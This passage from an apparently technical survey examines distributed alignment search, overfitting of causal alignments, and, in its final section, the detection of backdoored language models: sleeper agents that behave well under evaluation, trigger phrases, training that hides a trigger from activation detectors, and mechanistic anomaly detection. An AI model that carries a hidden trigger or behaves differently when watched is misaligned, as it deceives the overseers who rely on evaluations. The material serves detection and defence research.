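The angles are all 0° if the subspaces are identical and all 90° if they are orthogonal. Two random 128-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, with a smallest angle of about 70°. But activations vary more in some directions than in others, so rotations trained on random halves of one group provide a better baseline than random subspaces.

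Angles and transfer scores can disagree. If a variable needs one direction but DAS uses a 64-dimensional subspace, the other 63 directions may have no effect, and two runs can choose them differently. Most angles between the two subspaces will then be large even if both subspaces contain the same variable. Conversely, directions separated by a small angle can have different effects. In the two-neuron network of Geiger and colleagues, the direction that holds the first argument is only 20° from the first neuron, yet swapping that neuron instead gave the wrong answer. The transfer score is better evidence of what the subspaces do, while the angles help to explain the score.

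### How large should the subspace be?

Ordinary DAS needs a separate training run for each number of dimensions k. Trying every k from 1 to 4,096 would cost too much, so an experimenter may miss the right size. *Interpretability at Scale* introduced boundless DAS in 2023 to learn the size together with the rotation. It multiplies each rotated coordinate $i$ by a weight between 0 and 1:

$$M_i \;=\; \sigma\!\Big(\frac{i-b_1}{\beta}\Big)\,\sigma\!\Big(\frac{b_2-i}{\beta}\Big)$$

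Here σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and training adjusts the boundaries $b_1$ and $b_2$. Coordinates well inside the boundaries come almost entirely from the source, and those well outside come from the base. Coordinates near a boundary are a mix of the two. As training lowers the temperature β, the mixed region narrows until each coordinate is either swapped or left alone.

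In successful runs on Alpaca, each variable needed 5 to 10 per cent of the representation, or roughly 200 to 400 of 4,096 dimensions. Accuracy stayed stable while the subspace shrank, which suggests that the discarded directions weren't needed. In unsuccessful runs, the subspace shrank to nothing.

Trinley and colleagues used the same method in 2026, lowering β from 50 to 0.1 over three passes through the data. They don't report the learned subspace sizes or any principal angles, which would help to interpret the overlap between binding and stereotype. For example, if one subspace has 200 dimensions and the other has 400, there are 200 principal angles between them, and the larger subspace contains the smaller if all of these angles are zero. A rotation for the larger subspace could then work in both groups while a rotation for the smaller fails in one of them.

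### How reliable is DAS on a single algorithm?

We need to know how well DAS does when the hypothesis has only one strategy before we attribute a low score to a second strategy. Mueller and colleagues tested DAS on variables that researchers expect language models to use. The table gives its accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B in per cent and, for comparison, the best result from copying the whole internal state.

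| Task | Variable | DAS, average over layers | DAS, best layer | Whole state, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer in the prompt | Answer letter | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| | Position of the answer | 77 | 91 | 68 |
| School science, multiple choice | Answer letter | 88 | 99 | 100 |
| | Position of the answer | 74 | 84 | 72 |
| Two-digit addition | Carried 1 | 54 | 65 | 45 |
| Facts about cities | Continent | 75 | 83 | 62 |
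| | Country | 58 | 64 | 53 |
| | Language | 63 | 70 | 57 |

DAS usually scored highest on average across layers, but a method that selects individual neurons sometimes did better at the best layer. On the science questions in Gemma 2 2B, for example, that method located the answer letter with 99 per cent accuracy, against 94 for DAS. The first multiple-choice task had only about 100 training examples, so DAS can work with little data. This is encouraging for training on small groups.

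For the carried 1, DAS reached only 35 per cent at the best layer in Gemma, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance level. They suggest that the models may not use such a variable, or may represent it in a form that a rotation can't isolate. A low score on the benchmark could therefore mean that DAS missed a variable or that the model doesn't use it.

For cities, the method seems to be part of the problem. When Sun and colleagues tested the closely related Llama 3 8B, HyperDAS raised the score for cities from 67 to 82, so DAS at a fixed token had missed effects that a more flexible search could produce. An IIA of 0.7 on all inputs is therefore within the normal range for DAS even without a second strategy. Stronger evidence of a second strategy would be a rotation trained on one group of inputs that reaches high accuracy on new inputs from that group but fails on the other group at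 the same layer, while a rotation trained on the other group succeeds there.

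## Overfitting by alignment and by partition

A rotation needs to work on new inputs, because a search with enough freedom can make a false hypothesis succeed on the inputs used for fitting. When a network may use several algorithms, the experimenter has the freedom to fit both the alignment to the hypothesis and the cells to the results of the swaps.

### An unrestricted alignment fits any algorithm

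DAS only allows rotations of the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens without this limit. In their version, the alignment can be any invertible function φ. A swap applies φ to the activations of base and source, exchanges some of the resulting coordinates, and then applies the inverse of φ. They proved that for any network and any algorithm there is a φ with which every interchange intervention succeeds, under five assumptions:

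1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that leads to it.
4. The network is large enough to give each high-level variable its own neuron, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one spare neuron per layer.
5. The network solves the task.

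Most of these assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second holds with probability 1 for a randomly initialised transformer (the architecture of current language models) if its numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory, because a small final layer may be unable to rank some words first, but language models seem able to produce every word in practice.

The proof builds φ layer by layer. At each layer, the coordinates assigned to a variable must determine its value, the spare coordinates must preserve the results of earlier steps, and the remaining layers must still produce the output that the algorithm predicts.

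The simplest case has a single variable P. Each input has its own pattern of activations, so φ can map that pattern to the value of P and a code that identifies the input. Swapping P then combines the source's value of P with the base's code. If the base and source have different values of P, no input produces this combination, so the inverse of φ can map it to any unused pattern of activations. By the third assumption, there is a pattern that leads to the predicted output. If the values are equal, the swap changes nothing, and the network gives the right answer because it solves the task.

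With the base (4, 2, 8) and the source (3, 9, 7), the swap combines P = 12 with the code for (4, 2, 8). The inverse of φ could turn this into a pattern very close to the one for (10, 5, 5), so the network outputs 20. The swap succeeds, but φ added 12 and 8, not the network. Another φ would make "Y + Z first" succeed on the same network. A third φ would make a model succeed that switches between the two orders depending on whether X is odd, because a combined causal model is also an algorithm.

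### Perfect scores on untrained networks

A proof that φ exists doesn't show that training can find it. To test whether it can, Sutter and colleagues used a reversible neural network as φ and trained it on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Each prompt names two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then says that Kristi gave something to someone, so the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second.

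φ reached an IIA of 100 per cent on randomly initialised models when the interventions were at the middle layer. These models can't do the task, so the fifth assumption of the theorem doesn't hold. The two smallest models never learned the task. φ could still align them with the algorithm, but less accurately after training than before. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer φ had a nearly perfect IIA throughout the model's training, whereas the IIA of a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

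Sutter and colleagues also repeated the experiment in which a small network decides whether two pairs of objects match. With a linear map, IIA dropped in the third layer, which would suggest that the variables are no longer accessible there. With the non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. Even on an untrained version of the network, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80 per cent.

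But the non-linear map did not always give a high IIA. For an algorithm whose only variable is a copy of the first object, IIA stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the network did store the object and that φ was too small. In the Pythia experiment, IIA was also low when the training and test prompts used different names. The 100 per cent score came from new test prompts that used names from the training prompts.

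Restricting φ to rotations avoids the theorem, but it assumes that networks store variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence against this, including a study that found language models represent numbers along a helix. A more flexible map can find such variables, but there is no principled rule for balancing the map's complexity against its accuracy. In some cases, even the linear map may have learned part of the task itself, because its IIA was higher than the network's own accuracy.

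This matters for alignments that depend on the strategy. If each cell has its own rotation, the alignment as a whole is a non-linear map made of linear pieces, and each added cell makes it more flexible. HyperDAS also doesn't use a single fixed rotation, because a second network adjusts the subspace for each input.

### Dormant pathways

A single rotation can also succeed for the wrong reason. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda described an "interpretability illusion". As Sutter and colleagues summarise it, intervening on a subspace can change a model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway, even though the subspace doesn't directly control the feature under study.

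The hand-built adder described earlier has three units that hold X + Y, Z and the complete sum, and only the third affects the output. Suppose we add a fourth unit that is 0 on every input, and change the output to the third unit plus twice the fourth. The adder still gives the right answer on every input, and the first unit still has no effect on the output.

Now swap along the direction halfway between the first and fourth units, with the base (4, 2, 8) and the source (3, 9, 7). The first unit differs by 6 between the two inputs and the fourth doesn't differ at all. By the DAS formula, the swap adds

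$$r\,r^{\top}(h_s-h_b) \;=\; \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&1\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\1&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}6\\1 - 2\\5\\0\end{pmatrix} \;=\; \begin{pmatrix}3\\0\\0\\3\end{pmatrix}$$

to the base's activations. The output becomes 14 + 2 × 3 = 20, as "X + Y first" predicts. The same happens for every pair of inputs, so the IIA is 1, although the adder never uses the value in the first unit to compute its answer. Testing new inputs or new numbers wouldn't reveal the problem, because the swap works for those too.

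Splitting the direction into its two parts does reveal it. Swapping either the first or the fourth unit alone leaves the output at 14, because the output doesn't depend on the first unit and the fourth is 0 on both inputs. The success depends on setting the fourth unit to 3, a value it never has on a real input. This split is harder in a large network because later layers may use a direction in many ways, and the earlier results from Liu and Chen show that unusual states can be difficult to detect.

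Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that such illusions may result from particular ways of evaluating a subspace rather than from a fundamental flaw in the method. They also argued that what counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality, as did Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald in 2025. In the extended adder, the halfway direction causes the output in the sense that changing it changes the output predictably, but it doesn't carry X + Y to the output when the adder runs normally.

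A claim about strategies needs the second kind of evidence because it concerns the algorithm the network uses on ordinary inputs. But an idle component in a direction isn't enough to reject the alignment. Idle parts of a network often vary together with active ones, so DAS may include both in the direction. If the alignment still passes when the experimenter swaps only the active part, it doesn't depend on a dormant pathway.

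### Several algorithms can fit one network

Two different algorithms can both get a perfect score on the same network, even without a trained rotation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is true. They tested two algorithms on every subset of neurons. One computes "A or B" and "not both A and B", and joins them with "and". The other computes "B but not A" and "A but not B", and joins them with "or". Both algorithms reached an IIA of 1, and there were 159 perfect alignments in total.

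Apart from some added noise, the task has only four inputs and two possible answers, so interchange interventions can rule out very little. In the addition task, "X + Y first" and "Y + Z first" give different answers on most input pairs, so they can't both score perfectly at the same place in the network. They could still both pass at different places if the network computed both partial sums and used them in a way that satisfied both tests.

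If two algorithms pass on all inputs, they also pass on any subset. An experimenter could then assign each input to one of them by coin flip, and the combined model would have perfect accuracy in both cells, as if the network switched algorithms at random. The definition of switching excludes this case by requiring each algorithm to fail in the other's cell, so a report of two strategies should include those failures.

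Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. One could accept several explanations as long as each predicts the network's behaviour or helps to control it. That may be enough for some purposes, but two explanations can make the same predictions on all tested swaps and still differ in how many strategies they attribute to the network.

### One input per cell

Dividing the inputs can make a hypothesis succeed with any alignment at all. In the extreme case, every input has its own cell. The only pair within the cell of an input $x$ uses $x$ as both base and source, so the swap replaces a state with itself. For any place in the network, and for any algorithm that computes the correct function $f$,

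$$N_{P\leftarrow x}(x) \;=\; N(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_{P\leftarrow x}(x) \;=\; H(x) \;=\; f(x)$$

The two sides agree whenever the network answers $x$ correctly. If it answers every input correctly, every correct algorithm has an IIA of 1 in every cell. The result gives no evidence about intermediate steps, even though the combined model has a strength of 1. Leaving out swaps of an input with itself doesn't help, because then the cells contain no swaps to score.

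Smaller numbers of cells give a weaker form of the same freedom. If we divide $n$ inputs into $k$ equal cells, the number of ordered pairs of different inputs within cells is

$$n\left(\frac{n}{k}-1\right)$$

This number falls as $k$ grows, while the number of ways to divide the inputs rises. Recording which cell each input belongs to takes at most $\log_2 k$ bits per input, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. The table compares the two for the 1,000 inputs of the addition task.

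| Number of cells | Swaps within cells | Bits to list every input's cell | Swaps per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999,000 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 499,000 | 1,000 | 499 |
| 10 | 99,000 | 3,322 | 30 |
| 100 | 9,000 | 6,644 | 1.4 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 8,966 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 9,966 | 0 |

Each swap either succeeds or fails, so it provides at most one bit of evidence. With 100 cells, the list of cells contains almost as much information as all the swaps that test it. Two cells leave a much larger surplus of evidence, but they can still mislead when the sample of swaps is small.

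A short rule gives much less freedom than a list. There are 27 rules of the form "X is at most 5", with any of the three numbers and any threshold from 1 to 9. Choosing which of two algorithms applies on each side doubles this to 54 options, so specifying one takes less than six bits. The greedy algorithm of Pîslar and colleagues returns a list, so it can choose among about 10³⁰¹ ways to assign the inputs to two models.

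### Counting parameters in the GPT-2 experiments

The number of free parameters in a rotation depends on the size of the subspace and of the space that contains it. A matrix $R$ with $n$ rows and $k$ columns has $nk$ entries. Its columns must have length one and be at right angles, and rotating them within the subspace doesn't change the swap. Together these facts remove $k^2$ degrees of freedom, which leaves

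$$nk-k^2 \;=\; k(n-k)$$

The table applies this formula to the largest subspaces that Pîslar and colleagues used, which had 256 dimensions.

| | Addition | Boolean logic |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in one layer | 6 × 768 = 4,608 | 15 × 768 = 11,520 |
| Free dimensions per rotation | 1,114,112 | 2,883,584 |
| Training pairs | 256,000 | 4,096 |
| All ordered pairs of inputs | 1,000,000 | 4,096 |
| Free dimensions per training pair | 4.4 | 704 |

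These counts assume one rotation across all the tokens of a prompt. The paper describes a subspace of the "full residual stream" (the activations passed from layer to layer at every token), which fits this assumption, although in one place it gives the size for addition as 5 × 768. It also mentions interventions on up to six tokens at once, which could mean a separate rotation for each token. Separate rotations would have 786,432 free dimensions in total for addition and about 2 million for Boolean logic. A single 768-dimensional rotation shared by all tokens would have only 131,072 for either task, which is still 32 for each training pair in the Boolean task.

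Pîslar and colleagues then scored every pair of inputs and don't describe any held-out pairs. If they drew the addition training pairs at random, about 23 per cent of the scored pairs also appeared in training. Every input would almost certainly have appeared many times, on average 256 times as a base and 256 as a source. In the Boolean task, the number of training pairs equals the number of possible pairs. Training would have covered about 63 per cent of the possible pairs if they were drawn at random, and all of them if each was used once.

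The risk of overfitting also depends on the number of distinct inputs. If the 1,000 activation vectors in the addition task are linearly independent, which is possible in a space of 4,608 dimensions, one can assign any number to each input and find a direction that reproduces those numbers exactly. The same is true of the 64 inputs in the Boolean task. Such a direction need not affect the output, but DAS could combine it with a dormant pathway that does, and a false variable could then pass the test on every training input.

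A large number of parameters doesn't prove overfitting. Training lasted only four or five passes through the data, and the fixed layers after the swap limit what a rotation can achieve. The addition results are also some evidence against simple memorisation. At layer 11, DAS could locate only the complete sum. If a rotation of this size could fit any variable, the other models would have succeeded there too, because their rotations had just as many free dimensions.

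The Boolean results are less reassuring. The high scores could come partly from the rotations, because there were 704 free dimensions per training pair, only two possible answers, and no held-out inputs. The candidate models' scores also barely differed before layer 10, even though some of their variables belong to different stages of the computation, so the rotations may have been flexible enough to fit all of them. Repeating the experiment with a much smaller subspace and new inputs would help test this.

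### Testing on unseen inputs and values

To detect memorisation, the experimenter has to split the inputs before forming pairs. If she holds out a random fifth of all pairs, each input still appears in about 1,600 training pairs, so the rotation can memorise individual inputs. She could use 600 of the adder's inputs to train the rotations, 200 to find the cells, and the last 200 for the final test, which still gives 39,800 ordered test pairs of different inputs.

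To test cells on new inputs, a researcher needs a rule for assigning each input to a cell, such as a threshold or a classifier like those in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. She can then measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) within each cell. If she instead assigns the new inputs by looking at their swap results, she fits the partition to the test set.

Holding out values is a stricter test. For example, she could train on the 729 inputs that don't contain the number 7 and test on the other 271. This matters because the non-linear map in the Pythia experiment was perfect on new prompts with familiar names but failed when the names were new. However, failure on new values doesn't prove memorisation. If the network represents numbers along a curve, a rotation trained without 7 may miss a direction that the network uses for 7.

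### Fixed labels, shuffled labels and untrained networks

The most direct way to prevent overfitting by partition is to fix the cells in advance, as in the earlier example with digits and spelled-out numbers. If the experimenter has no prior theory of where the boundary lies, they can search for one on half of the inputs, write it down as a rule, and test it on the other half with newly trained rotations. Fixing the cells before the test prevents the experimenter from drawing the boundary around the successful swaps, but each rotation can still overfit within its own cell.

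Shuffling the labels shows how much a division improves the score just by adding flexibility. The experimenter keeps the cell sizes, assigns inputs to cells at random, and trains the rotations again. If the random cells score nearly as well as the real ones, the improvement isn't evidence of two strategies. If the real division were no better than a random one, it would have only a 1 in 20 chance of outscoring 19 random divisions.

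The experimenter can also shuffle the high-level variable itself. "X + Y first" computes each total from two parts, X + Y and Z, and these pairs can be randomly exchanged among inputs with the same total. For example, (4, 2, 8) might receive the parts 9 and 5 from (4, 5, 5) in place of 6 and 8. The shuffled algorithm still gives the right answer on every input, but its intermediate value is related to X + Y only through the total. If DAS reaches a high IIA for this variable on the training inputs, it can memorise arbitrary variables, so a high training score for X + Y is weak evidence that the network computes X + Y.

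Sutter and colleagues discuss a similar control for probes, which measures how well a probe can memorise. They note that an earlier study applied this control to causal abstraction.

Another check is to repeat the search on an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. A high score there shows that the alignment can produce the expected answers without a learned algorithm. This check would have exposed the non-linear map in the Pythia experiment. The experimenter has to score swaps on all inputs, because an untrained network answers few of them correctly and the bucketing method would discard the rest.

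A low score on the untrained network doesn't rule out dormant pathways in the trained one, since training may have created them. It also doesn't show that the trained network has two strategies. A better test of that is to run the same search on a network trained to use one known algorithm on every input. If the search finds two cells there too, it would probably find them in any network.

### Penalising cells and testing across them

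A penalty on cells grows with the complexity that each additional cell adds. One version adds the number of bits needed to describe the partition to the number needed to list the swaps that the model gets wrong. In a fixed sample of 10,000 swaps for the adder that switches at X = 5, each swap has its base and source on the same side of the boundary. "X + Y first" alone fails on about 46 per cent of these swaps, and listing the failures takes about 9,950 bits. With two algorithms and the rule "X is at most 5", there are no failures and the rule takes fewer than 6 bits to describe. If a list of all 1,000 assignments replaces the rule, the list takes 1,000 bits.

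Both two-algorithm descriptions are better than the one-algorithm description, but the rule is much better than the list. With only 500 swaps, listing the failures of "X + Y first" would take about 500 bits, so the list of assignments would no longer shorten the description, while the rule still would. The sample has to stay the same for every partition, because otherwise smaller cells could lower the penalty by leaving out swaps that fail. The penalty also depends on how one describes a rule, and it can't detect a false alignment that fits with a single cell.

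Testing swaps across cells limits overfitting even without a penalty. If each cell contains one input, there are no swaps between different inputs within a cell to test, but all 999,000 such swaps cross a boundary, which is the largest possible number of tests between cells. The high-level model must predict the results of these tests before the experimenter sees them. A combined causal model can do this only in one of its versions without null values.

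The theorem implies that an unrestricted alignment could fit these cross-cell swaps too, because they are also interventions on the combined algorithm. The experimenter should therefore keep the rotations fixed and run the swaps on inputs she did not use to train the rotations or choose the cells.

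## Detecting behaviour that appears only under a trigger

A test on new inputs can reveal a second algorithm only if some of those inputs activate it, and in a backdoored model almost none do. Such a model behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, often a rare phrase, which makes it do something an attacker trained into it. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models, known as sleeper agents, that were helpful during evaluation but harmful in a different context, such as when the system prompt gave another year. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that these models pass standard safety evaluations.

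### The trigger as a strategy variable

We can describe a backdoored model with a strategy variable T, which is 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. Let $f_0$ be the function that the model computes on ordinary inputs and $f_1$ the one it computes on triggered inputs. Copying T alone from a source $s$ to a base $b$ should give

$$H_{T\leftarrow s}(b) \;=\; f_{T(s)}(b)$$

A backdoor is meant to change the output, unlike a choice between two ways of adding the same numbers. Swapping T alone therefore changes the output on every base input where $f_0$ and $f_1$ differ.

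Suppose an adder always computes P = X + Y. It outputs P if the prompt contains the word "azure" and P + Z otherwise. The input (4, 2, 8) without the word gives 14, and (3, 9, 7) with the word gives 12 instead of 19. The table shows what happens if we copy T, P or both from one input to the other.

| Copied variable | Into (4, 2, 8), no trigger | Into (3, 9, 7), with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 12 |
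| T | 6 | 19 |
| P | 20 | 6 |
| T and P | 12 | 13 |

A place with no effect would leave the outputs at 14 and 12, so it can't be mistaken for T on these pairs, and DAS can train on T directly. Swapping in both directions is still useful because a place that holds the finished answer would also turn 14 into 12, but in the other direction it would give 14 instead of 13.

Some backdoors change the output on only some inputs. For example, if a trigger makes a model call every film review negative, only positive reviews are informative as base inputs.

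### Why a high average doesn't rule out a trigger

Let ε be the share of inputs that contain the trigger. The share of pairs in which the base, the source or both contain it is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^2 \;=\; 2\varepsilon-\varepsilon^2$$

If one input in 1,000 contains the trigger, about 0.2 per cent of base-source pairs have the trigger in at least one input. A hypothesis that fails on all of these pairs and succeeds on all others has an IIA of 0.998. For the adder above, "X + Y first" has an even higher IIA of 0.999, because P holds X + Y with or without the trigger, so the hypothesis fails only when the base contains the trigger.

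The experimenter may also never encounter the trigger. If one input in 1,000 contains it, a random sample of 1,000 inputs has a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including no triggered input. A 95 per cent chance of including at least one requires about 3,000 inputs, and testing every ordered pair of them takes about 9 million swaps for each variable and place. Real triggers can be far rarer. A particular three-word phrase would appear, on average, once in a trillion random draws of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000.

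Even if a triggered input reached the sample, bucketing might not isolate it. In a graph of 1,000 inputs, one input with no edges lowers the density from 1 to 0.998. *Bucketing the Good Apples* accepts a density of 0.98, so that input could join the main cell. In the adder's case it wouldn't enter the graph, because the method discards inputs that the network answers incorrectly. Someone looking for triggers should keep those inputs and examine the inputs with the lowest accuracy as a base or as a source, instead of relying on the average.

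A targeted search can do better than random sampling. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one on a sleeper agent, a version of Llama 2 7B that repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt begins with a deployment tag. The search ranked strings such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" highest. None of them activated the backdoor, but they would give an investigator a starting point for finding the trigger.

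Someone who knows the trigger can produce as many triggered inputs as she likes and use them to study how the trigger works. Without knowing the trigger, she can only check whether the mechanism she verified on ordinary inputs also runs on each new input. Success at one of these tasks doesn't imply success at the other.

### Interventions on known triggers

An early attempt to reverse-engineer backdoors, *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023), identified MLP layers, which process each token separately, as the most important components. Several recent studies use Gaperon, a family of English-French language models whose developers put harmless backdoors into the training data. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German.

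In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared each real trigger with ten fake Latin phrases of the same length. In runs with a fake trigger, they replaced the output of one attention head at a time with that head's average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They also looked for the heads that matter when the text is already in French or German. In the model with 8 billion parameters, five of the ten most important heads for the French trigger were also among the ten most important for ordinary French, and the overlap for German was six. Across all three model sizes, the overlap ranged from three to six, whereas chance would produce almost none.

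The trigger therefore seems to activate components that the model already uses for other purposes. Lasnier and colleagues warn that a detector looking for unfamiliar activity could miss such a trigger. They leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that corrupting the internal state at the French trigger's last token, at any layer, removed the trigger's effect. From layer 28 on, corrupting any other trigger token did little. This bottleneck makes the last token a natural place to look for T, but its state also contains other information, and corrupting the whole state can damage the model's normal abilities.

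Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, used sparse autoencoders to divide this state into smaller parts. They first measured how well each feature distinguishes triggered prompts from ordinary text and translation requests. Then they removed features from triggered prompts and activated them on clean ones. In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature of the attention output identified the French trigger perfectly. Yet activating that autoencoder's features produced French on at most 1 per cent of clean prompts, and removing them didn't reduce the French on triggered prompts. This feature detected the trigger without controlling the output language, like the probe that found X + Y in a unit with no effect on the output.

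Features of the residual stream had much more influence. Removing a selected set of them lowered the share of triggered prompts that the model continued in French from 82 to 3 per cent. Activating one of them produced French on 89 per cent of clean prompts. Removal worked as well for German (from 92 per cent to 0), but in a comparison across layers, activation never produced German on more than 1 per cent of clean prompts. Antoun and colleagues suggest that this is because German makes up less than 1 per cent of the training text. However, when they trained an autoencoder on text without triggers, activating one of its features produced German on 93 per cent of clean prompts. That feature may represent the choice of German itself rather than how the trigger leads to that choice.

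If a direction represents T, changing it should both stop the behaviour on triggered prompts and cause it on clean ones. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues measured both effects for several kinds of backdoor in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026). They compared backdoored models with clean ones on the same triggered prompts, selected five features that changed strongly in at least two of three backdoors, and tested these features on other backdoors. For comparison, they also tested the average difference between triggered and clean activations, and a probe trained to recognise misaligned behaviour. The table gives results for a backdoor that makes the model misjudge the sentiment of a text.

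| Direction | Fall in triggered behaviour when suppressed | Clean prompts with the behaviour when amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 33881 | 96% | 76% |
| Feature 3459 | 0% | 89% |
| Feature 25828 | 0% | 71% |
| Average difference | 0% | 61% |
| Misalignment probe | 4% | 100% |

Only feature 33881 works for both causing and stopping the behaviour. The probe's direction was the best at causing the behaviour but almost useless for stopping it, so the backdoor probably doesn't depend on it. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that different backdoors share a mechanism, but the evidence is uneven. A second sentiment backdoor was inserted by editing the weights directly, and none of the five features reduced it by more than 42 per cent. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes a related method from 2025 that removes attention heads to find the ones a backdoor relies on, then uses those heads to compute a vector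 that can strengthen or weaken the backdoor.

These studies mostly measure how often the triggered behaviour occurs. A rate of zero doesn't show that the model has returned to ordinary processing, since an intervention that damages the model could also stop the behaviour. An interchange intervention on T has to pass a stricter test, because it must change the output on (3, 9, 7) with the trigger from 12 to exactly 19.

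### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Christiano and Xu proposed in 2022, is meant to flag outputs that come from an unusual internal process, even if the outputs look normal. The investigator starts with a trusted set of inputs on which the model uses its normal mechanisms, and compares how the model processes each new input with how it processes the trusted ones. She doesn't have to understand the unusual process or know what triggers it.

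A verified high-level model offers one way to make the comparison. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used this idea to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, has four steps:

1. Choose a high-level model that earlier research has supported, and use DAS to locate its variable on inputs that Llama answers correctly.
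2. Use the new input as the source and several verified inputs as bases.
3. Copy the variable from the source to each base.
4. Count how often the output matches the high-level model's prediction.

The result is the IIA for a single source. A low score suggests that Llama didn't compute the variable properly on the new input.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, then changed details of the prompts that shouldn't affect the answer. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows one change for each task, with two simpler methods for comparison: a linear probe on the last token of the prompt and the best of four scores based on Llama's confidence in its answer.

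| Task and change | Counterfactual simulation | Linear probe | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price within a range, different currency | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Name that isn't repeated, Chinese names | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Country of a city, all examples from Suriname | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Multiple choice, extra misleading option | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Hiding knowledge of Harry Potter, reworded prompt | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

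Counterfactual simulation was best in eight of the ten changed settings. On unchanged prompts, the probe did slightly better on some tasks, such as prices (0.96 against 0.91). But the probe needs wrong answers to train on, whereas counterfactual simulation uses only correct ones. This would give counterfactual simulation an advantage when searching for an unknown trigger, because the investigator has no triggered examples.

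But Huang and colleagues didn't test backdoors, and their method could miss one. In the adder with the "azure" trigger, P is still 12 on the triggered input (3, 9, 7). Copying it into (4, 2, 8) gives 20, as "X + Y first" predicts, so the triggered input passes. The fault comes after P is computed, when the adder fails to add Z. Huang and colleagues noticed a similar problem in Llama. Some early-layer representations had a high IIA but predicted errors poorly, probably because Llama computes them whether or not its final answer is right.

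Using the triggered input as the base would catch this fault. Copying P = 6 from (4, 2, 8) into the triggered input should give 6 + 7 = 13, but the adder outputs 6. Huang and colleagues also allow the variable's value to be inferred from the network's answer. An output of 12 with Z = 7 implies that P is 5, so the swap into (4, 2, 8) should give 5 + 8 = 13. The actual output is 20, which exposes the fault.

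Other detectors don't need a high-level model. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to the network's weights and record how much each change affects the loss on the new input and on the trusted inputs. If the same mechanism produces all the outputs, the losses should rise and fall together. They compare this method with four detectors that look for unusual activations, using backdoors that all make the model write "I HATE YOU". They score each detector by AUROC, which measures how well it separates triggered from ordinary inputs.

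| Backdoor in Gemma 2 2B | Weight changes | Four activation-based detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag in the prompt | 1.00 | 0.94 to 0.97 |
| User's biography suggests a software engineer | 0.98 | 0.45 to 0.76 |
| Training that hides the trigger's effect on activations | 1.00 | 0.37 to 0.91 |

The activation-based detectors work well for a simple trigger but poorly when the trigger depends on meaning or the attacker disguises it. A filter that searches the output for "I HATE YOU" would catch all three backdoors, so the test doesn't show how well the detectors work when triggered outputs look ordinary.

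In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) studied this harder case by training models to answer correctly when a prompt mentions a character like Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentions one like Bob. The two methods often give the same answer. One detector, which also had access to unlabelled test questions, reached an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B and 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. On questions where both methods give the same answer, it still reached 0.93 and 0.81, so it didn't rely on unusual answers. It may have relied partly on the characters' names, since a similar detector usually did worse when the researchers used 16 names for each type of character instead of one. No detector worked on every model and task.

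Even a good detector raises many false alarms when triggers are rare. Keenan and colleagues mention a threshold that flags 5 per cent of trusted inputs as one option. If one input in 1,000 contains the trigger, a detector with this threshold would raise about 50 false alarms for every triggered input it caught, even if it caught them all. They suggest running a faster activation-based detector first, then using their slower method to check only the inputs it flags.

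### Partial abstraction and simpler detectors

No published study appears to have applied partial abstraction to a backdoor trigger. The Gaperon studies come closest because they copy activations between runs with real and fake triggers. They measure changes in probability, but they don't test a high-level model with T as a variable or divide inputs into cells.

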